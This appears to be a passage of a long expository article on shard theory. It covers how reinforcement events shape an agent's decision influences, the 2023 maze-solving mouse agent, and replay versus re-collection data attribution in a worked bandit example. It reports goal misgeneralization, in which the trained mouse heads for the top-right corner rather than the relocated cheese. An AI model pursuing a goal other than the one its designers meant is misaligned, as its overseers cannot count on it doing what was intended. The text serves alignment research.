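# Tracing learned decision influences back to the reinforcement events that formed them

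## What shard theory says about how decision influences form

Shard theory is a research program in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It studies how the rewards an agent receives in training relate to the values it ends up with. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began it in early 2022 and set out its main claims that September in *The shard theory of human values*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. They argue that the choices of a trained agent, human or artificial, come from many computations rather than a single goal. Each computation, called a decision influence, becomes active in some situations and pushes the agent in a particular direction. Pope and Turner group decision influences into larger units called shards, partly by whether they trace back to similar past occasions when reward changed the agent.

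This historical criterion is unusual in a description of a mind or a network. A researcher can usually say what a component does by examining it, but to say that a network contains a shard in the full sense, she also has to know how the network came to be that way. She has to trace an influence in the trained network back to the events that formed it. This is close to hopeless for people, because nobody has a record of every reward in a childhood, but the developers of an artificial agent can keep such a record.

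### Reinforcement learning in a few steps

The agent's policy is a rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is usually written π_θ(a | s), where s is the situation, a is the action, and θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes. Developers let the policy act and record each run, called a rollout, which might be an episode of a game or a sampled answer from a language model. A program or a human judge then scores the rollout, and the score is the reward.

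Raw reward is a poor guide to what the agent should do more of. Five points is good where the policy usually earns two and bad where it usually earns nine. Many algorithms therefore work with the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average in that situation. In its simplest form the parameter update is

θ ← θ + α Σ_t A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action taken at step t more probable in that situation. The advantage A_t sets the sign and size of the move, and the learning rate α scales it. Suppose a policy gives "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, with one adjustable score per action, and goes left with an advantage of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the probability of "left" to about 0.525. An advantage of −1 would lower it to 0.475, and an advantage of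 zero would leave it unchanged.

A reinforcement event is an occasion on which reward leads the learning algorithm to change the network's parameters. Reward enters the formula only through the advantage, which multiplies the change. Turner compares reward to a separate learning rate for each piece of data. The formula works whether or not the network comes to represent reward.

Three facts make it harder to trace influences back to reinforcement events. A single update usually pools many rollouts, so one change in the parameters mixes many reinforcement events. The same parameters serve many situations, so an event in one situation can shift behavior in another. The policy also gathers its own data. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview of the program, stresses that a reinforcement learner's outputs affect what it later observes, and so what later changes it. In supervised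 learning, a model's outputs do not affect the examples it trains on.

Developers often save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher can use a series of checkpoints to see roughly when a behavior appeared, but cannot tell from them alone which events produced it.

### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner start with human learning. They assume that the cortex is initially more or less random and learns partly by predicting its own input and partly by reinforcement from hardwired circuits. Those circuits can respond only to simple things, such as sugar on the tongue.

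When a baby happens to get some juice, the sugar sets off the reward circuit, and the brain strengthens some of the computations that ran just before. (Credit assignment is the name for whatever process picks them out.) Those computations are then more likely to run the next time the baby sees a juice pouch, which makes the baby more likely to reach for it. Getting more juice strengthens them further. In time the baby has what Pope and Turner call a juice-shard, which becomes active in situations like the ones where juice turned up before. Once the baby can plan, the juice-shard affects plans too. Pope and Turner describe it as "bidding" for plans with juice in them, which means only that the shard fires in ways that made juice plans more likely in the past. For example, the shard will tend to call up a memory of juice if doing so used to tip the baby's planning towards juice, but there is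 no reason to expect this otherwise.

Udell works through a similar case with a lollipop and is more explicit about credit assignment. He imagines a crude rule that strengthens whatever ran in the last thirty seconds, minus whatever was running just before that. The baby cries, a lollipop comes close, the red disk in the middle of the visual field triggers a reach, and sugar arrives. Crying and reaching both gain strength, and from then on one can lead into the other. Any twitch in those thirty seconds also gains strength. Udell expects most twitches to fade, because they do not reliably lead to more sugar, and a few to survive as tics. Reward can therefore strengthen a computation that did nothing to bring it about, and a search for the events behind an influence will find such computations along with those that did contribute.

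A second example comes from *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher. When someone sees a friend smile, their reward center activates, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. These decisions lead to different behavior, but on this theory they belong together because the same kind of event strengthened both.

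### The two halves of the definition

Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". This definition describes both the computations that certain contexts activate in the agent now and the past reinforcement events that led to them.

Shard theory's account of how influences act on present decisions explains a good deal even without its account of how they formed. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope gave the example of a person who hides Oreos from himself. If he had one fixed value for Oreos and another for fitness, he would strike a balance between them and leave the packet where it was, since hiding it would only deprive him of information. Hiding it makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates influences that are otherwise inactive, and if other influences, active when he thinks about his health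 in the abstract, steer him away from seeing one.

That may be why definitions of shards so often omit the historical half. In the same AXRP conversation, Pope described shards as "contextually-activated computations that eventually output some factor which influences your decisions", without mentioning the past. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Shard Theory* likewise defines shards as contextually activated computations that steer behavior. It mentions reinforcement in the next sentence, as what makes a shard more likely to fire again. Turner has both included and omitted the history. In one discussion of what he meant by "values", he described the computations as "shaped into existence by past reinforcement" and said they often steer towards whatever reinforced them. His example was a small aversion to taking COVID tests, which he attributed to having once tested positive and realized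 that he would have to isolate alone. In a later summary of the theory, he wrote simply of "situationally activated goals".

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge offered a restatement in December 2022 that shows what the present half would amount to inside a network. He took a shard to be a subnetwork, only loosely coupled to the rest, that implements one behavior rewarded in the past. Each subnetwork becomes active to the degree that the current situation resembles those in which its behavior earned reward. The subnetworks then compete through something like a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. In the simplest version each influence i adds an amount b_i(s, a) to the score of each action:

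π(a | s) = exp(Σ_i b_i(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Σ_i b_i(s, a′))

Say the baby can only reach or lie down, that the juice influence adds 2 to the score for reaching, and that tiredness adds 1 to the score for lying down. The baby then reaches with probability 0.73. Without the juice influence, the probability would be 0.27, and the difference measures how strong the influence is in that situation.

Real networks may not divide neatly into separate decision influences. Millidge pointed out that a network could first classify its situation and then choose a single action, with no competing behaviors. Or it could be one big circuit, in which every reward shifts the probabilities of all actions by altering everything a little. He thought the evidence from other kinds of network was mixed. In a well-studied image classifier, later features depended on a great many earlier ones, while in transformers,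 the networks behind language models, researchers had isolated some fairly separate circuits. If the network is one big circuit, there may be no separate influence whose origins could be traced.

### Three ways to read "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events"

The historical half could be a definition, a causal claim or a prediction. People who discuss shard theory shift between these readings, which require very different evidence.

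Read as a definition, shard theory's account makes training history part of what a shard is. Two networks could have identical parameters even if one was trained and the other came by chance from a random number generator. They would respond identically to every input, yet only the trained one would have shards under this definition. If both had been trained, but by different routes, they would have different shards. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar point about minds with Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule double of Davidson that lightning happens to assemble in a swamp. He held that the double would have no thoughts, because it lacked the history that gives thoughts their content. No experiment on the two networks could show whether this reading is right, because they would behave alike in every experiment. The classification might still be useful, since nobody can read everything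 off a network's parameters, and knowing how it was trained could lead to predictions that inspection would miss.

On a causal reading, the phrase means that the influence would be absent or weaker without those events. An experiment can test this by training again with the events removed or altered and measuring the influence. But in a network that starts from random parameters and learns only by reinforcement, nearly everything depends on nearly every event, since each update changes most of the parameters. The claim is therefore worth testing only if it is selective. Removing the juice events should weaken the juice influence much more than removing the same number of other events would, and it should affect influences unrelated to juice less.

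Redundancy also makes tracing harder. If a baby has had a hundred juice events, removing any one of them will change little, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered. Many networks also do not start from random parameters. A language model has learned a great deal from text before its first reward, so reinforcement may only strengthen an influence that was already there. The influence might then be weaker without the reinforcement events but still present, which is a different finding about its origin than if it were absent.

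As a prediction, the phrase means that an influence should be strongest in contexts like those in which reward built it up. Turner relies on this reading most when he explains the theory informally. He suggests that people care more about a friend they can see because they mostly learned to care about the friend in the friend's presence. In obedience experiments, an authoritative man in a lab coat can get people to follow cruel orders. Turner doubts that a dog in the room would have the same effect, because in his view people learned to defer to those who looked like authorities. These explanations are plausible, but they come after the fact, and nobody knows the reinforcement history of the people in those experiments.

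With an artificial agent, a researcher can do better by looking up the training situations, predicting where the influence will be strong, and checking. This is by far the easiest test to run because it requires no retraining. It is also the weakest evidence about origins. Almost any learning system responds more reliably to inputs that resemble its training data, so many theories would lead one to expect a match between context and history. The prediction can also fail when the causal claim is true. If a juice habit spread to every bright object in the house and was strongest for a red ball, the juice events would still have caused it.

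### The objection that the definition is vague

Critics have complained from early on that shard theory is too imprecise to test. In December 2022 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, who had summarized the theory from outside the team, noted that it had no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. He urged its proponents to produce a formal version, even a toy one. Another critic, also summarizing the theory from outside the team, argued that if "shard" is only a name for certain sets of computations in a trained agent, then it is just a definition and no predictions follow from it.

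Most of the difficulty lies in the word "similar". Suppose a baby is handed a pouch of juice in the kitchen and later grabs a bottle of juice in the park. The reward is the taste of sugar both times, but the scenes and movements differ. Grouping events by what triggered the reward puts these two together, while grouping them by what the baby saw or did separates them and may give two shards instead of one. Events could also be grouped by which parameters they changed, and a later proposal does roughly this by having an algorithm cluster the updates. Calling events similar because they strengthened the same influence would be circular, since the influence counts as one shard only if its events were similar.

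"Downstream" is also imprecise. It might cover only the computations that helped to bring about the reward, or it might include twitches that happened to occur at the time. It is also unclear how remote an effect can be and still count. For example, if a first taste of juice sends the baby back to the kitchen, where it discovers biscuits, its liking for biscuits is in some sense downstream of the juice.

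Turner, a proponent of shard theory, accepts that it needs more precision but argues that a prediction can be gradable even when the intuitions behind it are informal, such as his own predictions about where a maze-solving network would go. He also insists that one cannot explain just any behavior by attributing it to a shard, because the shard should be active only in contexts that past credit assignment would have touched. Asked for falsifiable predictions about people, he replied that the theory was easiest to attack through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. Testing the theory as a whole was harder, he said, since nearly any arrangement of values could arise from a suitable history.

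Pope has defended some vagueness on principle. When the host of AXRP asked whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, he declined to say, because he thought having an opinion would be "confabulating a framework where there isn't evidence to support it".

Pope's caution seems right for questions about architecture, which researchers may settle by looking inside networks. It does not help with "similar", because looking inside networks cannot show which sense of the word Pope and Turner meant. Turner's replies help more, but mainly with the predictive reading, where a rough notion of similarity is often enough. For the causal reading, an experimenter needs a rule for deciding which events to remove.

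### What a full test needs

To fully test the historical criterion, a researcher first needs to identify an influence inside the network that she can measure and switch off. Switching it off should visibly change the agent's choices in some contexts and have little effect in others. Observing a habit in the agent's behavior is not enough, since several computations could produce the same habit. She also needs a way to recognize the influence at earlier checkpoints, where it may be weaker or take a different form.

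To trace an influence, a researcher needs the rollouts, the rewards or advantages, the order of the updates, and enough checkpoints to show when the influence grew, as well as the finished network. If the network learned from other data before reinforcement began, she also needs a checkpoint from just before the first reward to tell what it had already learned.

She has to choose the rule for similarity before she looks at the results. It could be based on what the agent saw, what it did, what earned the reward, or how the parameters changed. Her conclusion applies only to the rule she chose, because another rule might divide the same history differently.

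Finally, the experimenter needs a counterfactual that shows how the influence would have developed if the chosen events had gone differently. The comparison should include runs that lose the same number of unrelated events, because any cut in training may weaken an influence somewhat. After the cut, the experimenter can either keep all later training data the same (replay) or let the altered agent gather its own (re-collection). The choice matters because early events affect which later ones occur, as when a baby goes looking for more juice after its first taste.

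## The maze-solving agent of 2023 and why training histories have gone unexamined

In the best-known experiment associated with shard theory, Turner's team used an agent that another team had trained. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue something other than what their designers meant to reward. The network controlled a mouse that started in the bottom-left corner of a maze and earned reward only by reaching a piece of cheese. In the simplest version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved it afterwards, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

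They also trained networks with the cheese at random spots in a larger region, and Turner's team picked one trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. According to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the network has 3.5 million parameters and learned over 200 million time steps in 100,000 computer-generated mazes. When the cheese is placed anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes passes it by and heads for the top right, and in a few mazes reaches neither. The informative mazes have a fork where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. In about 5,000 of these, the mouse got the cheese 71% of the time.

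Much of the paper is about the network's internal activity and how to steer the mouse by editing that activity. Those experiments provide evidence about how the trained network makes its choices, which is the part of the definition of a shard that concerns the present.

### Predicting the mouse from its past

When a reader asked how the project related to shard theory, Turner answered with a list of claims. One was that researchers can use an agent's past reinforcement events to predict which of its goals will become active in a given situation. The mouse had only earned reward for cheese near the top-right corner, so cheese there should attract it more than cheese elsewhere.

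The team checked this with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the mouse reached the cheese, from a weighted sum of factors. Turner, Mini and colleagues published an early version in a March 2023 blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, fitting the regression on 8,000 mazes and testing it on 2,000 more. It was right 83% of the time, against 69% for always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese. The strongest factor was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not make a two-square detour for cheese farther away from it. The later paper used three factors and was similarly accurate, at 82.4%. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without the distance from cheese to corner, while dropping either of the other factors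 lowered it by less than a point.

Another factor, the fork's distance from the corner, had the opposite sign in the four-factor regression from the one Turner and his team expected. They had thought that a mouse facing a fork far from the corner would be less drawn to the cheese, because its situation would be less like the ones in which it had earned reward. The factor had the expected sign when they used it alone, but leaving it out of the full regression made the predictions clearly worse, and they wrote that they were confused. In the paper, this distance alone predicted slightly less well than always guessing "cheese", and the final regression left it out.

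Similarity to past rewards predicted the mouse's choice when measured by the cheese's location, but did not clearly predict it when measured by the mouse's location. Both are reasonable interpretations of "similar", and shard theory gives no basis for choosing between them in advance.

People could also reach similar predictions without shard theory. Before publishing any results, Turner invited readers to guess what the mouse would do (*Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, 2023). One reader, who had heard a little about the project, expected the mouse to head for the top right unless there was cheese within about five squares, since that seemed the simplest rule to learn. Another thought the pull of the cheese would fade faster when it lay below or to the left of the mouse, because the mouse had little practice moving that way in training. This second prediction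 relies on training history but not on shards. The corner result is good evidence that training situations affect the mouse's behavior, but only weak evidence for shard theory over rival explanations of that effect.

### What the team examined of the training

Nearly all the analysis covers one finished network. In March 2023 Turner and colleagues called it "the first and only net we looked at". By October, Mini and colleagues had added a brief comparison with other networks from the same source, one for each size of cheese region from 3×3 to 15×15. They ran the three-factor regression on about 550 mazes per network. They left out the two networks with the smallest regions, which never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

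The paper does not analyze earlier checkpoints or try to attribute the mouse's behavior to particular episodes. Turner's questions to readers were also about the trained policy. The closest to a question about the training process was whether a tenth of the original compute would be enough to retrain the network to seek only the cheese.

Mini, a member of the team, had retrained a network of the same kind, and the March post mentioned his forthcoming work on how the agent's abilities changed during training. We found no published version of that work, which might have shown when cheese-seeking and corner-seeking appeared, though not which rewards produced them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the maze as a simpler gridworld, and researchers have tracked an agent across training checkpoints in a similar gridworld.

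### Comparing agents with different pasts

Changing the cheese region is a real intervention on an agent's history. Langosco and colleagues found that as the region grew, the mouse became more likely to reach cheese placed at random, although it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The location of reward in training therefore affected the agent's later behavior, which supports a coarse form of the causal reading of the historical criterion.

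The comparison is coarse because enlarging the region changes nearly everything about training at once. The cheese appears in more places, the mouse has to turn away from the corner more often, and its first successes come in different mazes, which changes its later experience. Each region size also had only one network. The trend across the whole range is hard to attribute to chance, but a difference between any two networks could easily come from their random starts.

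The regressions across networks are harder still to interpret. If the mouse heads for the corner because it used to find cheese there, the cheese's distance from the corner might be expected to matter less for networks trained with cheese in a larger region. The weight on that distance was negative for all thirteen networks, but its size did not shrink steadily as the region grew: it was −1.9 for the 3×3 region, −1.3 for 5×5, −2.1 for 10×10 and −1.7 for 15×15. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of such weights, so this is weak evidence against that explanation. The one behavioral experiment Turner proposed before the project began concerned the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which he expected to matter even after allowing for the number of steps. The weight on this distance had the expected sign in nine of the thirteen networks, was zero in three and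 had the opposite sign in one.

A reader of the March post suggested a cleaner comparison that would keep the number of possible cheese squares the same and change only where they are. The 25 squares could be scattered over the maze, or the cheese could appear in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner. This would separate the effect of the cheese's location from the effect of how varied the locations were. The reader also asked what shard theory predicted the two-corner mouse would do when it missed the cheese. The team tentatively answered that it might have learned to go right in general or might have a separate shard for each corner, and they leaned towards the former. Their uncertainty means that the theory had no rule for deciding whether rewards in two corners are "similar" events.

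The original maze has a more basic problem, because the mouse earned every reward for both reaching cheese and going to the top right. Any influence towards the cheese and any influence towards the corner therefore come from the same episodes. Turner's team wrote of a "cheese shard" and a "top-right corner shard", but added that the mouse's goals were richer than those two. If shards are grouped by the episodes that formed them, these two should count as one.

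A more detailed history might still distinguish them. In a large maze, most of the mouse's moves only bring it nearer the corner, and the exact position of the cheese matters for the last few. In the smallest mazes, which measure 3×3, the cheese region covers the whole maze, so heading for the corner is not enough. Perhaps the mouse learned to look for cheese more from the small mazes than from the large ones. A researcher could test this by training one network without the small mazes and, as a control, another without the same number of rewarded episodes from larger mazes. If the idea is right, removing the small mazes should weaken cheese-seeking much more than corner-seeking. Comparing the thirteen networks cannot test this, because the cheese region covered the whole of a 3×3 maze for all of them, so none was trained without that experience.

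### A hundred agents with known training stages

The closest thing to a systematic study of this kind is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They also trained agents in mazes, but the goal was an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others had a second stage of training with a different goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and counted how often it reached each one first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Their main analysis covers 108 agents.

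They set out to study how an agent's goals carry over to new situations, not to test shard theory. They do cite the maze paper, though, and call the link between training and learned values "an untapped well of potential insight".

Agents went on valuing features of their first goal after a second stage that no longer rewarded those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the new feature of the second goal gained much less value than it otherwise would have. To explain such results, Brown and Young built a small model of how training changes what an agent values. An object has a list of features φ, and its value to the agent is φ·Sw. The ten numbers in w change during training. The matrix S, which does not, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to another. Training on a goal g raises that goal's value to a ceiling V. If w starts at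 zero, some other object φ′ ends up with the value

V · (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²

Suppose the entries of SSᵀ are 4 for every shape and 1 for every color, with no spillover. After training on a red cross, the shape accounts for four fifths of the value and the color for one fifth, so a blue cross is worth 0.8V and a red ring 0.2V. If the same agent then trains on a black cross, the shape already gives it a value of 0.8V. Only 0.2V is left to learn, and a fifth of that, 0.04V, goes to "black". If the agent had trained on the black cross from the start, "black" would have been worth 0.2V, so the same training produces a much weaker preference for black in an agent that already values crosses.

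Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A list of rewards is therefore not enough to trace an influence to its origins, because a reward's effect on an agent depends on what the agent has already learned. It is less clear how much this matters overall. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model, while a version that considered only the last stage did worse.

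The matrix SSᵀ also offers an answer to the complaint that "similar" has no definition. Under it, two goals are in effect similar to the extent that training on one raises the value of the other. The earlier worry was that a definition by effects would be circular. This one need not be, because Brown and Young could estimate the matrix from some agents and use it to predict others, including two-stage agents from one-stage agents alone.

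This falls some way short of a full test of the historical criterion. Brown and Young changed whole stages of three million steps, so they cannot tell which episodes within a stage mattered. They measured behavior but did not look for influences inside the networks, and they trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. We found no work on shards from 2025 or 2026 that tries to trace a decision influence to particular reinforcement events, although our search was short and could have missed some.

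### Why researchers have seldom looked further back

It is odd that so little of this work has happened, because the link between training and values was supposed to be the point of shard theory. In *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), Millidge read the theory as making empirical claims about how representations form during training. Nobody seems to have published an explanation for the neglect. Some of the likely reasons are hinted at in researchers' writing, and others are inferences from how reinforcement learning works.

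*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), a follow-up on the same maze network, notes that what exactly a shard is "remains unclear" and limits itself to whether cheese affects the mouse only in certain contexts. It found that the cheese's effect on the network fell off sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. A natural inference is that the vague definition steered researchers away from training history in particular, because removing a set of similar reinforcement events requires first deciding what "similar" means, while moving the cheese and watching the mouse does not.

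Several write-ups also show the habit of working on finished networks. The *Team Shard Status Report* included an early plan to take a trained coin-collecting agent out of its usual environment and see what it valued. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later follow-up to the maze paper, again studies the activations of a trained agent. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* ends with four proposals for further research, such as trying other network architectures, and none of them involves the agent's training. Part of the motive was speed. Turner's team wrote that they ran "fast experiments ASAP" and looked for the quickest route to interesting information, and editing a finished network is faster than training a new one.

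Pope's view of the evidence may also have played a part. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, he tentatively guessed that human learning within a lifetime supplies 60% of the evidence on how an agent's goals relate to what its training rewarded, and current machine learning only a small share. Someone who believes that has less reason to spend months on a maze agent's training logs, but it is only a guess that this affected anyone's choice of project.

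Attention then moved to language models, a shift that is partly documented. Within months of the maze post, Turner and several of the same colleagues were applying their steering methods to language models. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a 2026 collection of Minecraft-playing agents, notes that few examples of misaligned models outside language modeling are openly available. The collection includes 140 versions of one agent and more than 1,000 training checkpoints, which can be used to study how agents develop. But its training procedure, STEVE-1, works by imitation, so the checkpoints do not record a series of reinforcement events. The claim that the move to language models drew effort away from tracing training histories is an inference.

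The remaining reasons are all inferred. One is that the data are usually gone before anyone thinks of studying them. The maze agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that collects a batch of rollouts, updates the policy on it several times and then replaces it with a new batch. The old batches are lost unless someone arranges to keep them. Storage needn't have been an obstacle for the maze agent. Saving every image it saw would take about 2.5 terabytes without compression, but because a program generates each maze from a number, a researcher could rebuild the episodes from those numbers and a list of the mouse's moves, which would fit into a few hundred megabytes. She would still need checkpoints to work out the advantages.

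Suitable data attribution methods were also missing. Data attribution estimates how much a given piece of training data changed a given behavior of the trained model. The standard methods, designed for supervised learning, estimate what would happen if one example were removed and the rest stayed the same. The rest would not stay the same for an agent that gathers its own data. The first attribution method for online reinforcement learning appeared in 2025, two years after the maze paper.

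Without such a method, researchers can use leave-out retraining, which means training again without the chosen data. The maze agent took 200 million steps to train. If episodes lasted 50 steps on average, that is four million episodes, and nobody could retrain once for each. Removing episodes in groups is more practical, but runs differ by chance, so each condition needs several runs. Five ordinary runs, five without the chosen episodes and five without an equal number of other episodes would take three billion steps in total.

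Smaller agents take much less compute to train. The 108 agents in Brown and Young's main analysis took about 324 million steps in total, because the two-stage agents started as copies of the one-stage agents. That is fewer steps than two training runs of the 2023 maze agent, so compute alone cannot explain why nobody has run the experiment on a small agent.

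## A two-round bandit: what it means for a reward to have formed a policy

In a two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward at some fixed rate. If the agent chooses only twice, we can write out every training history it could have. An agent this simple cannot contain several competing influences, so it can't tell us whether shards exist, but it does show that "downstream of a reinforcement event" has at least two exact meanings, which give different answers even here.

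Rege (2026) works out both in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. The paper covers data attribution for any learner that gathers its own data, and Rege did not design it as a test of shard theory. Its starting point is that an event affects such a learner twice: it changes the parameters, and the changed parameters then alter what the agent does next, and so which data it learns from later.

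To measure an event's effect, Rege gives its update a weight w. At a weight of 1, training runs as usual. At a weight of 0, the agent still acts and receives the reward but does not learn from it. In the earlier example, the baby would drink the juice and learn nothing from it. Everything up to and including the event stays the same, and Rege defines two versions of what happens afterwards.

In a replay, the altered agent learns from the same later data that the original agent gathered. In a re-collection, which Rege calls conditional intervention, the altered agent chooses its own actions from then on and learns from the results. If later data do not depend on the learner, as in ordinary supervised learning, the two methods give the same result on average.

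This difference matters for the earlier open question of whether a baby's liking for biscuits depends on its first taste of juice, if the juice sent it back to the kitchen. The baby still gets its biscuits in a replay without the juice, because they are in the record, so the liking mostly survives. But in a re-collection, the baby may never go back to the kitchen and may never come to like biscuits.

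### The example step by step

The update rule below is Rege's, but the worked example and its numbers are new here and do not come from the paper. Let p be the probability that the agent pulls arm 1. After a pull that pays r, the new probability p′ satisfies

logit(p′) = logit(p) + α · w · r · g

where g is 1/p if the agent pulled arm 1 and −1/(1 − p) if it pulled arm 0. The logit of p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The learning rate is α. Dividing by the probability of the pull makes up for the fact that an agent learns about a rarely pulled arm less often. A reward of zero makes the whole update zero, which will matter later.

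Suppose that arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 and arm 0 always gives a reward of 0, that α is 0.5, and that p starts at 0.5. In round 1 the agent happens to pull arm 1. The logit rises from 0 by 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1, which brings p to 0.731.

In round 2 the agent pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.731. The logit then rises by 0.5/0.731 = 0.684, to 1.684, and p ends at 0.843. With probability 0.269 the agent pulls arm 0 instead and earns nothing, and p stays at 0.731. The final probability of arm 1 therefore averages 0.731 × 0.843 + 0.269 × 0.731, or 0.813.

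If the first update is suppressed, the agent enters round 2 with p = 0.5. If it pulls arm 1, the logit rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1 and p ends at 0.731. If it pulls arm 0, p stays at 0.5.

| Round 2 | How often it happens in the original run | Final p, original | Final p, first update suppressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward 1 | 0.731 | 0.843 | 0.731 | −0.112 |
| Arm 0, reward 0 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.500 | −0.231 |

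Replay keeps the second round as the original agent would have played it, so the two changes are weighted by 0.731 and 0.269. On average, suppressing the first update lowers the final probability of arm 1 by 0.144.

Under re-collection, the altered agent makes its own second choice, and it now picks each arm with probability 0.5. Its final probability averages 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6155, which is 0.198 below the original average.

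The difference between the two answers, 0.053, is the part of the event's effect that passed through the agent's second choice. Without the first update, the agent is 0.231 less likely to pull arm 1 in round 2, and for this altered agent, pulling arm 1 raises the final probability by 0.231. The product of the two is 0.053. Replay misses this part, over a quarter of the whole effect, because it treats the second reward as equally likely with or without the first update.

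Pope and Turner's account of the juice-shard relies on this kind of loop. Re-collection seems closer to what they describe, though their definition does not settle whether to use it or replay. Someone who takes "downstream" to mean only the changes the update itself made to the network would want replay.

### Splitting an influence in two

Rege's general result concerns small changes in the weight of an event. Write c for one possible course of later training, q(c) for its probability given everything up to the event, and F(c) for the final behavior of interest, here the final probability of arm 1. The influence of the event under re-collection is the rate at which the average of F changes as its weight w changes, starting from w = 1:

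influence = Σ_c q(c) · dF(c)/dw + Σ_c dq(c)/dw · F(c)

This is the product rule from calculus. The first sum measures how the outcome changes with the later data held fixed, so it is the expected influence under replay. The second sum corrects for the change in which data the agent gathers. It is zero if the event does not affect later data or if every possible course of training leads to the same final behavior.

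In the worked example the first sum is 0.132 and the second 0.022, for a total of 0.154. These are rates at the agent's normal weight. Extending them in a straight line to w = 0, where the event is suppressed altogether, predicts a fall of 0.154 under re-collection, but the true fall is 0.198. The two differ because the relation between weight and outcome is curved, and going to w = 0 is a large change in weight. A researcher could therefore calculate an influence correctly and still misjudge what would happen if she left the event out.

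### What the records can settle

Replay is practical because a researcher with the stored data, the learning rule and the right checkpoint can run the altered learner through the old record without access to the environment. But Rege proves that replays, however many are run, cannot in general also supply the re-collection answer.

The proof constructs a family of environments that are indistinguishable even with the best possible replay information. That information consists of the probability of every possible course of later training in the original run and the outcome of replaying each course at every weight. In each environment, the learner's state after the first event is 0, or ε if the event's weight changes by ε. The second round then produces a 1 with probability σ(γ × state), where σ is the inverse of the logit, and a 0 otherwise. The learner's final state is a copy of that outcome.

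In the original run the state is 0, so the outcome is 1 half the time, whatever γ is. A replay takes the outcome from the record, so changing the first event changes nothing for any γ. Under re-collection, the influence of the first event is γ/4, which is 1 when γ = 4 and −1 when γ = −4. No amount of replaying can distinguish these two cases, because a replay never tests how the environment would respond to a learner in a different state.

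The environments in this proof are odd, because they respond directly to the learner's internal state. Most environments respond only to what the agent does. For these Rege has a positive result, with several conditions:

- The situations and rewards the agent meets may depend on what has already happened, including its own past actions, but not on its parameters in any other way.
- The researcher knows the learning rule and can calculate the probability of each action from the parameters.
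- Any course of training that the altered agent could follow must have had some chance of occurring in the original run.
- The researcher can work out the final behavior of interest from the learner's final state and the recorded probabilities.

Under these conditions she can get the re-collection answer by reweighting the original data. She weights each recorded training run by the probability that the altered agent would have taken its actions, divided by the probability that the original agent would have taken them. In the worked example, the original agent pulls arm 1 in 73.1% of second rounds, and the altered agent would do so in 50%. Records with arm 1 therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.731 = 0.684, and records with arm 0 get a weight of 0.5/0.269 = 1.859. The weighted average of the altered agent's final probability is 0.6155, the same as if the altered agent had played.

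The 2023 maze agent appears to meet the first condition. A program generated the mazes without regard to the network, and what the mouse saw next depended only on the maze and its own moves. The condition would fail if a trainer privately tested the mouse and chose harder mazes as it improved, using an unrecorded rule. Rege proves that when the learner's state affects situations or rewards in some unknown way, the original data are not enough to settle the question.

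Even where the conditions hold, "the original data" means the full probability distribution over later histories, and one recorded training run is only a single draw from it. The weight for a long run is also a product of one ratio for every later action. After a sizable change to the agent, such products tend to be close to zero for almost all records and enormous for a few. Reweighting one log would be hopeless in practice for a run as long as the maze agent's.

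A researcher who still has the environment does not need the theorems about logged data. She can restart training from a checkpoint just before the event, suppress the update, let the agent continue, and compare several such runs with unaltered ones. The theorems matter most when nobody can rerun the environment, for example when the later data came from conversations with real users.

Rege also defines a compromise between the two counterfactuals. The altered agent keeps learning throughout, but it gathers its own data only for the next L rounds. After that, data arrive with the probabilities they would have had for an unaltered agent with the same history. Setting L to zero gives the average replay, and extending it to the end of training gives full re-collection. The error from stopping early is exactly the sum of what the remaining rounds would have added to the correction. A researcher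 can therefore justify a small L by showing that these later contributions are small.

### When replay is close enough

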